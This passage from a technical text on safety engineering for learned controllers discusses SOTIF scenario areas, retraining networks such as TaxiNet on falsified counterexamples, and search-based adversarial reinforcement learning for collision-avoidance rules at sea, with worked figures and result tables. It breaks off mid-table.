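ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system misreads a scene. It formally applies to series-production road vehicles, not to TaxiNet, but its way of sorting scenarios is useful for other systems too.

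The sorting uses two distinctions: whether a scenario causes hazardous behaviour, and whether the developers know about it.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's requirements for the two hazardous areas. Developers should reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in area 2 to an acceptable level by functional modification, and address area 3 through verification and validation. Falsification helps with area 3 because finding a hazardous scenario moves it to area 2. A successful repair then moves it to area 1.

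The size of an area reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are, so repairing a hundred rare scenarios may reduce risk less than repairing a single common one. Reichenbächer and colleagues also note that developers who rely on low exposure must consider whether the triggering condition and the dangerous situation tend to occur together. For example, low sun often coincides with the journey to work or school, when more people are at risk of being hit.

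Restriction and redesign both fall under clause 8 of the standard, which covers functional modifications. ISO (2022) defines a functional modification as an "alteration of a functional specification", and the clause has separate headings for system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. Retraining fits this definition awkwardly because it can leave the specification unchanged. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists enhancing system components among the clause's measures, and retraining a network seems to be such an enhancement.

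In their account, every modification goes back into the specification and design, and the process starts again. This makes sense especially for retraining, because any regression in the new network is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody finds it.

It is also needed after a restriction. The hazard analysis is explicitly not limited to the operational design domain, so developers can't dismiss a hazard by declaring its conditions outside the domain. ISO counts a driver switching the system on outside its domain as misuse, even if the car has a component to prevent this. It also lists leaving the domain during a trip as an example of an event that needs a response from the driver or the system.

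The 2022 text is the first full edition and is still current. It replaced a preliminary version from 2019 and added a clause on monitoring after release. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, and a second edition had reached ISO's working-draft stage by July 2026, so clause numbers and requirements may change.

### A delivery robot in low sun

The following figures are invented. A delivery robot meets low sun on wet ground in 4% of requested trips. It fails in 5% of those trips and in 0.05% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is

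$$0.04 \times 5\% + 0.96 \times 0.05\% = 0.248\%.$$

Retraining cuts the failure rate in low sun on wet ground to 1% but raises it elsewhere to 0.08%. The overall rate falls to 0.04 × 1% + 0.96 × 0.08%, or about 0.117%. About two-thirds of the remaining failures occur in ordinary conditions.

Exclusion means refusing the 4% of trips. If the robot recognises every such trip in advance and refusing it causes no harm, only 0.96 × 0.05% = 0.048% of requested trips fail, but 4% go unserved.

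Exclusion results in the fewest failures, but it also loses trips. Per 100,000 requests, it prevents about 69 more failures than retraining and loses 4,000 trips, or about 58 trips for each extra failure prevented. Exclusion is therefore better if a failure is worse than about 58 lost trips. That is probably the case if a typical failure is a robot rolling into traffic, but probably not if it is a robot getting stuck and needing collection.

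The ranking also changes with exposure. In the next table, the failure rates stay the same and each failure counts as 50 lost trips, so the total loss in trips is 50 times the number of failures plus the number of unserved trips.

| Exposure | Option | Failures per 100,000 requests | Unserved trips | Total cost in lost trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No change | 75 | 0 | 3,738 |
| 0.5% | Retrain | 85 | 0 | 4,230 |
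| 0.5% | Exclude | 50 | 500 | 2,988 |
| 4% | No change | 248 | 0 | 12,400 |
| 4% | Retrain | 117 | 0 | 5,840 |
| 4% | Exclude | 48 | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| 20% | No change | 1,040 | 0 | 52,000 |
| 20% | Retrain | 264 | 0 | 13,200 |
| 20% | Exclude | 40 | 20,000 | 22,000 |

At 0.5% exposure, retraining is worse than doing nothing, because the small regression affects the other 99.5% of trips. Retraining reduces total failures only when exposure is above about 0.74%. It is better than exclusion above about 2.9%, though that figure depends on the assumed value of a lost trip.

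The comparison so far treats every failure as equally bad. If a failure in low sun is ten times as harmful as one elsewhere, then at 4% exposure, exclusion prevents the equivalent of about 429 more ordinary failures than retraining does. Exclusion is then the better choice if an ordinary failure is worse than losing about nine trips.

### Excluding first and retraining later

Engineers can exclude a condition temporarily while they retrain the controller. This is often the sensible first step when the condition is easy to recognise, because it lowers the risk at once. Suppose the robots receive 100,000 requests a month and retraining takes three months. Over that period, the exclusion would cut failures from 744 to 144 but leave 12,000 trips unserved.

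When the new network is ready, the operator has to decide whether to reopen the excluded condition. Reopening it restores 4,000 trips a month but raises failures from 48 to 117, so the threshold of 58 lost trips per failure applies again. Installing the new network and keeping the exclusion would make little sense, because the regression would raise failures to 77 and the 4,000 trips would still go unserved.

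Changing the architecture could work better than either retraining or restriction alone. The robot could use the retrained network in low sun on wet ground and the old one everywhere else. With perfect switching, it would fail about 88 times per 100,000 requests and wouldn't have to refuse any. Like an exclusion, this requires the robot to recognise the condition, but if it fails to, the old network just stays in control, as before.

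A drawback of a temporary exclusion is that the robots stop collecting data in the condition the engineers need to study. The engineers have to get that data another way, such as by driving the robots remotely at those times or simulating the scenes. It also helps to set in advance the failure rates the new network must reach, in low sun and elsewhere, before the exclusion ends. Otherwise, pressure to restore the lost trips may determine when it ends.

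## Retraining on failures when the correct output is known

The simulator supplied the aircraft's true position for every picture, so Fremont and colleagues could label as many new TaxiNet pictures as they liked. They retrained the network by supervised learning, which adjusts a network until its outputs match the given answers. When labels are this easy to get, the main decision is which pictures to train on. That choice matters a lot. The group retrained TaxiNet in six ways, and the resulting networks met the specification in 73% to 86% of runs.

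### Where the correct answers come from

For a network that interprets images, the simulator usually supplies the correct output. For example, the image generator that Dreossi and colleagues built for their car-detection tests places every car in the scene, so it can also record the exact box around each one.

For a network that chooses actions, engineers need an expert, a controller that acts well but is too slow, or needs too much information, to run on the machine. A common choice is model-predictive control (MPC), which uses the equations of motion to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (2019), Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan used MPC to train small networks to steer a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor along a set path. In *Learning Distributed Controllers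 for V-Formation* (2020), Roy, Smolka and colleagues used it to train a network to fly seven simulated aircraft in a V. Their expert planned for the whole flock at once and took about 1.7 seconds to compute each step, while the trained network runs separately on each aircraft and takes 1.5 milliseconds. An expert can also be another trained network. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a separately trained driving policy takes over in difficult traffic scenes.

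An expert can be wrong. Clavière and colleagues' MPC is designed to stay close to the path but doesn't account for the boundary that the vehicle must not cross, so it isn't guaranteed to meet the specification. A sensible precaution is to run the expert from each failing state and discard the states where it fails too. The network may also pick up the expert's habits. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes how openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, was retrained in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The retrained system still caused some front collisions. In 31 of the 35 for which the human driver's timing was known, it was running ahead of that timing, typically by two seconds. The paper names the expert's rule for setting the pace as one possible contributor.

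Often there are several correct answers, and the choice between them affects the result. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested two choices on a model that predicts a car's path for the next four seconds from a camera picture. When a predicted path led to a collision or left the road, the first choice of label was the path the human driver took in that scene. Because the human may have driven quite differently for reasons unrelated to the failure, the second choice was the path from a bank of human paths that was closest to the failed one and safe in the same scene. With the same failures, training on the human's own path raised a composite driving score from 87.7 to 88.2 out of 100, and training on the closest safe path raised it to 88.6. The closest safe paths themselves scored slightly lower on average than the human paths (95.4 against 95.8), so they probably helped more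 because they required a smaller change to the model's predictions.

Sun and colleagues also discarded collisions in which they could not reliably locate the other object in the camera image, because even an accurate label is of little use if it depends on something not visible in the image.

### Building the new training set

Before training, engineers should set some of the failures aside for testing. Dreossi and colleagues trained on half of theirs and set the other half aside. It also makes sense to drop failures that no controller could have avoided.

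The next step is to select from the remaining failures. The VERIFAI toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues can pick failures at random from its error table, pick the ones most similar to each other, or generate new ones from the pattern it finds in the table. Random picks are the safest default when the failures have several causes, because similar failures may all have the same cause.

An expert can label any state in a failed run. Clavière and colleagues computed the MPC's action at states along each failed run and kept the states where it clearly differed from the network's. Roy and colleagues took the first $k$ states of each failed 50-step run and had the expert fly 50 steps from each. They call this k-fold retraining, which is unrelated to k-fold cross-validation.

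They argue that $k$ should be neither too small nor too large. If $k$ is small, the new data may miss the mistake, since a network can fly well for ten steps and then choose a bad action. If $k$ is large, the data fills up with states that only a long series of mistakes can produce, such as a flock that has already split in two, and a better network should never reach those states. After several rounds of retraining, the flock ended up in formation in 93.0% of test runs with $k$ at 10, 95.0% with $k$ at 30, and 95.2% with $k$ at 35. The difference between 30 and 35 is within the sampling error of 10,000 test runs. A larger $k$ also produces more training data, which may explain some of the improvement from 10 to 30.

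A few failures provide little information about nearby conditions, so engineers add varied examples from those conditions. For TaxiNet's runway crossing, these would be pictures of the same place at other times of day, under different cloud cover, and from other positions and headings. Each picture needs its own label because the correct output changes with the aircraft's position. Near-copies add little, so one of Dreossi and colleagues' sampling methods requires a minimum distance between the conditions of any two counterexamples.

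Engineers then have to decide how much failure data to mix with the old data. Clavière and colleagues warn that a network trained only on failures is likely to fit those and lose its earlier correct behaviour, so they kept all the old data and added a fixed number of new examples each round. For the car, they started with 200 examples and added 100 per round, so failure data made up a third of the set after one round and half after two.

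The best ratio of counterexamples to original training data can change from one round of retraining to the next. Dreossi and colleagues tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original training set. On the newest failures, 17% worked best in the first round, 50% in the second and 17% again in the third. The ratio therefore needs tuning, on data kept out of both training and the final test.

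After training, engineers retest the new network in the closed loop, and any new failures can start another round. DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a well-known version of this process. *OPTED* (2026) describes it as running the current controller, having an expert label the states it visits, adding them to the training set and retraining. DAgger labels ordinary states as well as failures, while Clavière and colleagues search for failed runs and label only those.

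### How the mix changes what training minimises

Training minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number for how wrong an answer is. Divide the conditions into regions. Let $w_r$ be the share of training examples from region $r$, and let $L_r(\theta)$ be the average loss there for a network with parameters $\theta$. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

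$$L(\theta) = \sum_r w_r\,L_r(\theta).$$

The shares add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Fremont and colleagues changed the shares, as shown in the next table, to emphasise TaxiNet's crossing and the start of the runway. The losses of the two networks, A and B, are invented.

| Distance along the runway | Original share | New share | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
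| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average with original shares | | | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Average with new shares | | | 0.52 | 0.375 |

A has the lower average loss with the original shares, so training should lead towards A. With the new shares, training should lead towards B, which is better at the crossing but worse over 60% of the runway. An engineer who watches only the training loss would not notice the regression, because the regions that got worse now have little weight in that loss.

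This trade-off exists only if no available network does well everywhere. A larger network might match A on the easy stretches and B on the hard ones, in which case the shares would matter much less.

The shares also determine how many examples each region has. Fremont and colleagues did not change the size of the training set, so the stretch from 400 to 1,200 m kept only a quarter of its pictures. To emphasise the crossing as strongly without removing pictures from that stretch, they would have needed a set four times as large. They suggest that further improvement might require larger training sets.

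If a region holds a share $s$ of the existing examples and engineers add more from that region, equal to a fraction $a$ of the existing set's size, its share becomes $(s+a)/(1+a)$. For example, if the region starts with 10% of the set and the additions enlarge the set by 20%, its share rises to 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

### Three ways to retrain TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues tried three kinds of retraining. One used a new, broad dataset. This approach doesn't require a correct diagnosis of the failures, and it can close gaps that nobody has noticed. It is a good first choice when the original training data was narrow or poorly documented. However, a difficult region still gets few examples if it covers only a small part of the conditions.

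Engineers can retrain the controller on a new dataset that has more examples from the regions where it failed, without increasing the total number of examples. This can make the controller perform worse in other regions, as happened with TaxiNet. The approach also depends on the engineers having found the right regions.

Further training on added failures starts from the existing network and keeps the existing data. It usually requires the least compute, and for very large models it may be the only practical option. The table gives the results of all three options.

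| Training data | How the group trained | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Original network | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New broad set | New network, same amount of data | 82% | 3.9% |
| New broad set, more even sampling | New network, same amount of data | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set weighted towards the crossing and the runway's start | New network, same amount of data | 86% | 0.5% |
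| Broad set plus 20% more broad pictures | 20 further passes through the data | 85% | Not given |
| Broad set plus 20% from the learned failure distribution | 20 further passes through the data | 82% | Not given |
| Broad set plus 20% from the crossing only | 20 further passes through the data | 73% | Not given |

Most of the improvement came from breadth. The new broad set added about 27 percentage points with no more pictures than before, and the weighted set did only four points better than the broad set.

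The networks in the last three rows all started from the one trained on the first broad set. The two additions aimed at failures should be compared with the 85% from ordinary pictures, since all three networks had the same amount of extra data and training. The learned failure distribution came out three points lower, and the crossing pictures twelve points lower. If the only comparison had been with the starting network, the learned distribution would have seemed to have no effect, because the result was 82% before and after.

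The group does not explain why the narrowest addition did harm. The crossing's larger share of the training set cannot alone explain it. The added pictures came from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 m and raised its share from 10% to 25%, but the weighted set also took about 25% of its pictures from that stretch, and the network trained on it did best. The set with added crossing pictures also contained more pictures of the rest of the runway than the weighted set did.

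This explanation is conjecture. The weighted network learned everything together from the start, while the other network started from a working solution, which retraining may have distorted to fit the crossing. The group also added crossing pictures to the second network's validation set, which developers normally use to compare versions of a network during training. If the group used it that way, the added pictures would have favoured versions that did well at the crossing. The group kept the broad validation set for the weighted network.

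Neither idea fully explains the result for the learned failure distribution. That addition was nearly as concentrated on the crossing, and the group handled its training and validation data in the same way. Yet the network trained on it met the specification nine points more often. Most of the other added pictures showed the approach to the crossing and the start of the runway, and that variety may have helped. Chance could also account for part of the gap, because two networks trained on the same data can turn out differently. The group reports a single figure for each option, so readers cannot tell how much chance contributed. Training each version several times with different random seeds would have shown this.

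### When failures are worth more than ordinary data

Roy and colleagues found the opposite of the TaxiNet result. Their first network, trained on 350,000 ordinary examples, succeeded in 90.1% of runs. Expanding the data to about 1.1 million examples raised the success rate to 90.5% when they added only ordinary examples, and to 95.2% when they added examples from failed runs over several rounds. The network trained on failures also did better on flocks larger than any in training, with a success rate of 84% against 75% for flocks of 15 aircraft.

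The results probably differ because the flight network had already learned most of what it could from ordinary examples, while TaxiNet had not. TaxiNet gained three points from 20% more ordinary pictures and some further training, whereas the flight network gained less than half a point from roughly three times as much data. Before collecting any failures, engineers can test whether more ordinary data still reduces the failure rate. If it does, adding ordinary data is the simpler and safer option. If the failure rate has levelled off, collecting failures for retraining is worth the effort.

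The flight network's failure data was also much more varied than TaxiNet's. The first round of the best experiment used 992 failed runs from random starting positions, with 35 states from each, and the expert demonstrated a full recovery from every one. TaxiNet's crossing pictures all showed the same 200 m of runway.

Dreossi and colleagues give further evidence that variety matters. They started with a network trained on 1,500 generated road scenes and added different kinds of pictures to the training set. They tested each version on a mixed set of scenes that the original network had got wrong. Precision is the share of reported cars that were really there, and recall is the share of real cars that the network found.

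| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 70% | 81% |
| 750 counterexamples from random sampling | 77% | 88% |
| 750 counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 80% | 88% |
| 750 counterexamples from the cross-entropy method | 78% | 79% |
| 250 pictures chosen with the error table | 77% | 88% |

Counterexamples from the cross-entropy method improved recall by only about three points, while the more varied ones from the other two methods improved it by about 12. 250 pictures chosen with the error table were about as useful as 750 random counterexamples.

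The experiment did not include a comparison with retraining on 750 new ordinary pictures. After TaxiNet, that would be the most useful comparison to add, because some of the gain may come from having more new scenes of any kind. The group did check for regressions. Precision on the original test set was 98.5% before retraining and stayed at 98% or higher in all three rounds.

Later rounds of retraining tend to help less. In Roy and colleagues' best experiment, successive rounds raised the success rate from 90.1% to 93.0%, 93.9%, 94.5% and 95.2%, and a further round brought no improvement. *Lao Siji* also reports no clear gain from a second round. Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6 hours for the first round, 14 for the second and 26 for the third, and gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign of a better network. This is weak evidence,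 because the search may also be poorly suited to finding the failures that remain.

If the failures persist, the network may be too small. Clavière and colleagues retrained until their search found no more failures within a fixed budget, and they succeeded in 44 of 50 cases, usually within five rounds. They chose each network's size at random. In the car tests, all 16 networks with at least five neurons in the first layer succeeded, while five of the nine with three or four were still failing after 25 rounds. The paths differed too, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a small network has to get worse in one region to improve in another.

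### Fine-tuning large driving and robot models

These experiments used small networks that engineers could retrain from scratch. By 2026, many groups were working with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements and can have billions of parameters. Developers usually adapt these models by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, so the risks of TaxiNet's last option are relevant again.

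The gains from labelled failures can be modest. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on the closest safe paths reduced the share of test scenes in which the car left the drivable area from 4.2% to 3.6%, but at-fault collisions hardly changed. The test covered only four seconds in recorded scenes, where other road users do not react to the car, so it is weak evidence of how errors build up over a longer drive. A later stage of reinforcement learning improved the overall score more.

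In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They diagnosed why four driving models failed, generated new scenes with the same weakness, and retrained the models on the original data plus the new scenes. Average success rates rose from 22–37% to 86–93%. However, the test scenes came from the same generators as the training scenes, and all were critical situations such as sudden braking or a wrong-way driver. The results therefore show that the models learned to handle this kind of scene, but not whether ordinary driving got better or worse.

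Adding more demonstrations of correct behaviour can also worsen performance. In one *Lao Siji* experiment, removing a block of additional imitation examples improved the driving score by 0.033 (uncertainty range 0.014 to 0.054) on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Retraining on failures can make a controller worse when the correct output is unknown. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, studied a robot arm model on four long tasks, such as stacking bowls. They had 50 failed runs per task but no record of what the robot should have done instead. Marking each run as a success or a failure, training on both, and then asking the model for a success lowered the average success rate from 49.5% to 40.75%. On the task of putting bread in a basket, the rate fell from 52% to 29%. Marking only the part of each run after things went wrong lowered the average less, to 46%. Fine-tuning on correct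 demonstrations alone gave 52.75%.

Yu and colleagues' own method reached 60.5%. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains an add-on with about 0.5% as many parameters. The add-on learns from correct demonstrations which adjustments lead to sensible movements, and from failed runs when to intervene. It is also trained to do nothing in states where the original model is reliable. Engineers who do have correct labels could use the same design, because it addresses the problem with TaxiNet, where a repair for one region changed the behaviour in all the others.

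*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces retraining with direct edits to a model's parameters. One target was a failure that still occurred in 84 of 505 runs after extensive fine-tuning on the task and accounted for about half of all failures. The method looks for a pattern of internal activity that marks when the robot gets stuck, then builds the correction into neurons that are otherwise almost never active. The fixes change about 6,000 of 3.35 billion parameters, which should limit side effects. A small edit can still change the robot's behaviour in unexpected situations, so an edited model needs the same retest as a retrained one.

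## Training while a search keeps looking for failures

Reinforcement learning does not need a correct output for each failure, so a counterexample can serve as a training scenario. Training puts the controller back into the conditions where it failed and lets it learn a better response by trial and error.

Training changes the controller, so its failures change too. Some old counterexamples no longer cause failures, and new ones appear in conditions the controller used to handle safely. Engineers can therefore repeat the search throughout training, each time against the current version of the controller.

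### Learned adversaries and searched ones

An early version of this idea used a second network instead of a search. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary that disturbs the system while the controller tries to do its task. Whatever the controller gains, the adversary loses. Let $\mu$ be the controller's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $\nu$ the adversary's. At time $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, the two players take actions $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $r$ is the controller's reward. Training looks for

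$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), the equilibrium gives the most robust behaviour but is typically hard to find with deep networks. Training can cycle instead. For example, a vessel learns to pass on the left, the adversary learns to block the left, the vessel switches to the right, and the adversary follows. An adversary that is too strong at the start can also hinder training, because a controller that always fails learns little. The 2023 paper makes an equilibrium easier to find by also rewarding both players for keeping some randomness in their actions. *Robust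 Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the adversary so that the environment gets harder gradually.

A network adversary also needs a reward that defines failure, which is hard to write by hand for complicated requirements. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) replaced the network with falsification of a temporal-logic specification. The specification already defines failure, so the adversary needs no separate reward. They used the cross-entropy method to search for counterexamples and trained controllers for emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. In tests, these controllers violated the specification less often than controllers trained with a network adversary or without an adversary.

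A learned adversary has the advantage that it can react to the controller during a run, whereas a search like the one described next fixes the whole sequence of disturbances beforehand. But engineers have to train it separately for each system, which Müller and colleagues call tedious.

### The ship experiment, step by step

Müller and colleagues applied the search-based approach to the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. They used three rules, which say when a vessel must give way in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter. All three have the form

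$$\text{always}\big(E \Rightarrow \text{eventually}_{[50,120]}\,T \;\wedge\; \text{eventually}_{[50,190]}\,\neg C\big).$$

Here $E$ means that an encounter begins and lasts at least 50 seconds, $T$ that the vessel has turned by at least 20 degrees, and $C$ that the two vessels are on a collision course. The numbers in brackets are seconds from the start of the encounter. So the vessel has 70 seconds to make its turn once the encounter has lasted 50 seconds, and 140 seconds to get off the collision course.

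The algorithm works as follows, with the settings listed in the preprint.

1. Training starts with an empty pool of scenarios.
2. Every 5,000 training steps, the program draws six setups. Each gives a destination and starting positions, headings and speeds for both vessels, from ranges likely to produce an encounter.
3. For each setup, the program searches for a sequence of 100 accelerations and turns by the other vessel, the opponent, that makes the current policy break a rule. It stops when it finds a violation or uses up its budget.
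4. The program adds the setup and the opponent's movements to the pool, even if the search found no violation. The pool holds 100 scenarios, and when it is full, each new one pushes out the oldest.
5. The program picks a scenario from the pool at random, lets the controller sail it, and records the states, actions and rewards.
6. At regular intervals, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation updates the policy from these records. The loop continues for five million training steps.

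The search can take far more simulation steps than the training. Five million training steps allow 1,000 rounds of search and so about 6,000 scenarios. In the preprint, the search for each scenario may simulate up to 100 runs of 100 steps, for a total of at most 60 million steps, or 12 times as many as the training. A search that needs fewer simulations would help. On one specification that most competing tools failed to falsify, the method of Kötz and colleagues needed 4.8 experiments on average, though it succeeded in only six of ten attempts. But it relies on a learned model of the system, which engineers would probably have to refit as the controller changed.

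The first-in, first-out rule keeps the practice scenarios relevant. With six new scenarios per round, the whole pool is replaced in about 17 rounds, or less than 2% of the training. However, the controller may repeat an old mistake after the scenarios that corrected it have left the pool, and the search is not guaranteed to find that mistake again. Storing all the counterexamples outside the pool would take few resources and would let engineers check the final policy against them.

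### An opponent that obeys the rules

Without limits on its behaviour, the opponent could chase the other vessel and ram it. That would not reveal a fault in the controller, and training on such runs could teach the controller to flee from everything. Müller and colleagues therefore require the opponent to follow the rules too. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, it has to hold its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, both vessels must give way, so the program makes the opponent turn about 20 degrees to starboard and then hold that course.

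They also use only one opponent. With two, the search could easily create a situation in which no policy could obey every rule, because one rule would require the vessel to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it while another would require it to turn for a vessel crossing its path.

These limits make unavoidable failures less likely but do not rule them out. The opponent can still manoeuvre freely until the encounter begins, and it might turn into the other vessel's path too late for anyone to respond. Engineers could check how many of the practice scenarios have a solution by using a second controller, or an invariant set where they can compute one.

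### Vacuous compliance

A vessel that never enters an encounter never breaks any of the three rules, so its compliance is vacuous.

To steer the search away from it, Müller and colleagues score the two halves of each rule separately. One number, $\rho_{\text{in}}$, measures how far a run is from an encounter, and another, $\rho_{\text{out}}$, measures how well the vessel gives way once an encounter occurs. The search minimises

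$$J = \begin{cases} B + \rho_{\text{in}} & \text{if no encounter occurs,}\\ \rho_{\text{out}} & \text{if one does,}\end{cases}$$

where $B$ is a large constant. Suppose $B$ is 1,000. A run that comes within 40 of an encounter scores 1,040, a run with an encounter in which the vessel gives way by a margin of 12 scores 12, and a run in which it fails by 5 scores −5. Any run with an encounter therefore beats any run without one. The group also converts distances, angles and speeds into approximate times, for example by dividing a distance by the maximum speed, so that no single quantity dominates the score.

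The reward has to address the same problem, because a vessel that only lost points for breaking a rule could avoid the penalty by keeping away from all traffic. In the ship experiment, a vessel earns nothing for vacuous compliance, gains 3 points for giving way correctly, and loses 3 points for failing to do so. The program assigns these points after 190 seconds, when the encounter can be judged, rather than at the end of the run, because a long delay makes it harder to learn which action earned the reward.

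Vacuous compliance can also make test results look better than they are, as the next table shows. For each method, the group trained several policies with different random seeds and tested them on random scenarios. It trained the baseline policies only on random scenarios, and each of the others on scenarios from one of three optimisers: CMA-ES (an evolutionary search method), particle swarm optimisation, or simulated annealing.

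| Result on random scenarios | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Runs with an encounter | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Complied, runs with an encounter | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

The third row shows that policies trained with the search were much better at giving way, and their results varied less from seed to seed, although the first row alone suggests that the search made almost no difference. The choice of optimiser hardly mattered.

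Both rows are accurate, and the first is not just an artefact. The share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.6%, because the new policies handled encounters better but entered many more of them. Whether that is progress depends on whether the earlier policies avoided encounters sensibly, by staying clear of other vessels in good time, or by wandering off. The two groups of policies also faced different encounters, since each policy's steering affects which encounters occur. Part of the rise from 78.3% to about 90% could therefore reflect easier encounters.

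The group also tested the policies on searched scenarios, where compliance was 35.9% for the baseline and about 72% for the policies trained with a search. This supports the view that the search-trained policies are better at giving way. But the scenarios came from those policies' own training pools, so the test partly measures how well they handle cases they had trained on, and they still failed in more than a quarter of them.

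Random training includes few encounters, so some of the improvement may come from training on more encounters rather than from the counterexamples. A useful extra baseline would be a controller trained on random scenarios that all contain an encounter but are not chosen to make it fail.

### Why fewer vessels reached their goal

The policies trained with a search reached their goal in about 45% of random scenarios, compared with 75.1% for the baseline. An obvious explanation is that giving way more often makes vessels run out of time.

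In the preprint's settings, a run lasts at most 1,000 seconds, and the vessel starts at 7.5 m/s, typically about 6.5 km from its goal. It only has to come within 250 m of the goal, so a direct trip at that speed takes about 830 seconds and leaves 170 to spare. If the vessel turns 20 degrees off its course until it is 900 m to the side, the minimum distance allowed between vessels, and then returns at the same angle, the detour adds about 320 m, or 42 seconds. By this rough estimate, a single careful detour should make only the longest trips late.

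The number of encounters supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the share of runs with an encounter by the compliance in those runs shows that the baseline gave way correctly in about 16% of all runs, and the CMA-ES policies in about 34%. This share rose by about 17 percentage points, while the share of runs that missed the goal rose by nearly 30. If giving way was no more likely to make the new policies miss the goal than the baseline, it could explain at most 17 of those points. Either the new policies took much longer detours than the rules require, or something else went wrong.

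On the searched scenarios, every policy reached the goal in only 26% to 31% of runs. The baseline often failed to give way, so time spent obeying the rules is unlikely to be the main reason it did so poorly. A run ends as soon as the vessels come within 900 m of each other, which may have stopped many of the baseline's runs before it reached the goal.

Another possible cause is that the practice pool contains only searched scenarios, in which vessels seldom reach the goal, so the policies get little practice at finishing an undisturbed trip. The reward may also contribute, because one correct response to an encounter earns 3 points, as much as the bonus for reaching the goal. Speed could matter too, because the reward does not penalize sailing at 5 m/s, even though a typical trip at that speed takes 1,250 seconds and fails.

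Engineers could tell these explanations apart by recording why each run ended, how fast the vessel sailed and how far it strayed from the direct route. They could also retrain with some ordinary scenarios included, just as they would keep old data when retraining on labelled failures. If the goal-reaching rate recovers and compliance does not fall, the problem was the mix of training scenarios.

### Training against computed bounds

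Each counterexample is a single run, and a controller can learn to handle it but still fail in slightly different conditions. An alternative is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the controller could take the system to from a whole block of starting states, and to penalise any part of that set that is unsafe.

In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) did this for a simulated rectangular robot that moves between two rooms through a corridor. They first trained a network on 500 collision-free paths. Such a network is likely to be safe near those paths but is not guaranteed to be safe elsewhere. They then divided the robot's possible positions and headings into boxes, called cells, and retrained the network in a loop.

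For each cell, the program computes lower and upper limits on the network's output, layer by layer, and adds them to the cell's own limits to get a larger box. Every state the robot can reach from the cell in one step lies inside this box. In an invented one-dimensional example, the robot is between 0.90 m and 0.95 m along a corridor with a wall at 1.00 m, and one step moves it by 0.01 times the network's output. If the output lies between 2 and 8 across the cell, the next position lies between 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 m and 0.95 + 0.08 = 1.03 m, so the box extends 0.03 m into the wall.

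The robot might still be safe. For example, the output might fall steadily from 8 at 0.90 m to 2 at 0.95 m, slowing the robot as it approaches the wall. The robot would then end the step at 0.98 m or less, wherever in the cell it started. The box is too large because it combines the furthest position with the highest output, which never occur together. Splitting the cell in half reduces the error. The output lies between 5 and 8 in the first half and between 2 and 5 in the second, so the boxes end at 1.005 m and 1.00 m, and the overlap with the wall shrinks from 0.03 m to 0.005 m.

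Smaller cells give tighter limits but take more computation, so Vlantis and colleagues split only the cells whose boxes overlap unsafe states. For two of their three networks, this required 6,990 and 5,536 cells, compared with at least 14,000 for an equally fine uniform grid.

The overlap then goes into the loss that training minimises:

$$J^{*}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{c} V_c(\theta)^2.$$

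Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $J$ mainly measures how far the network departs from the example paths, $V_c$ measures how much of the box for cell $c$ lies outside the safe states, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety. The group raised $\lambda$ from zero over 50 rounds. They recomputed the cells in each round because every change to the network changes the boxes.

| Network | Cells | Fall in bounded unsafe volume | Rise in $J$ |
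|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | Fine | 84.6% | 7.2% |
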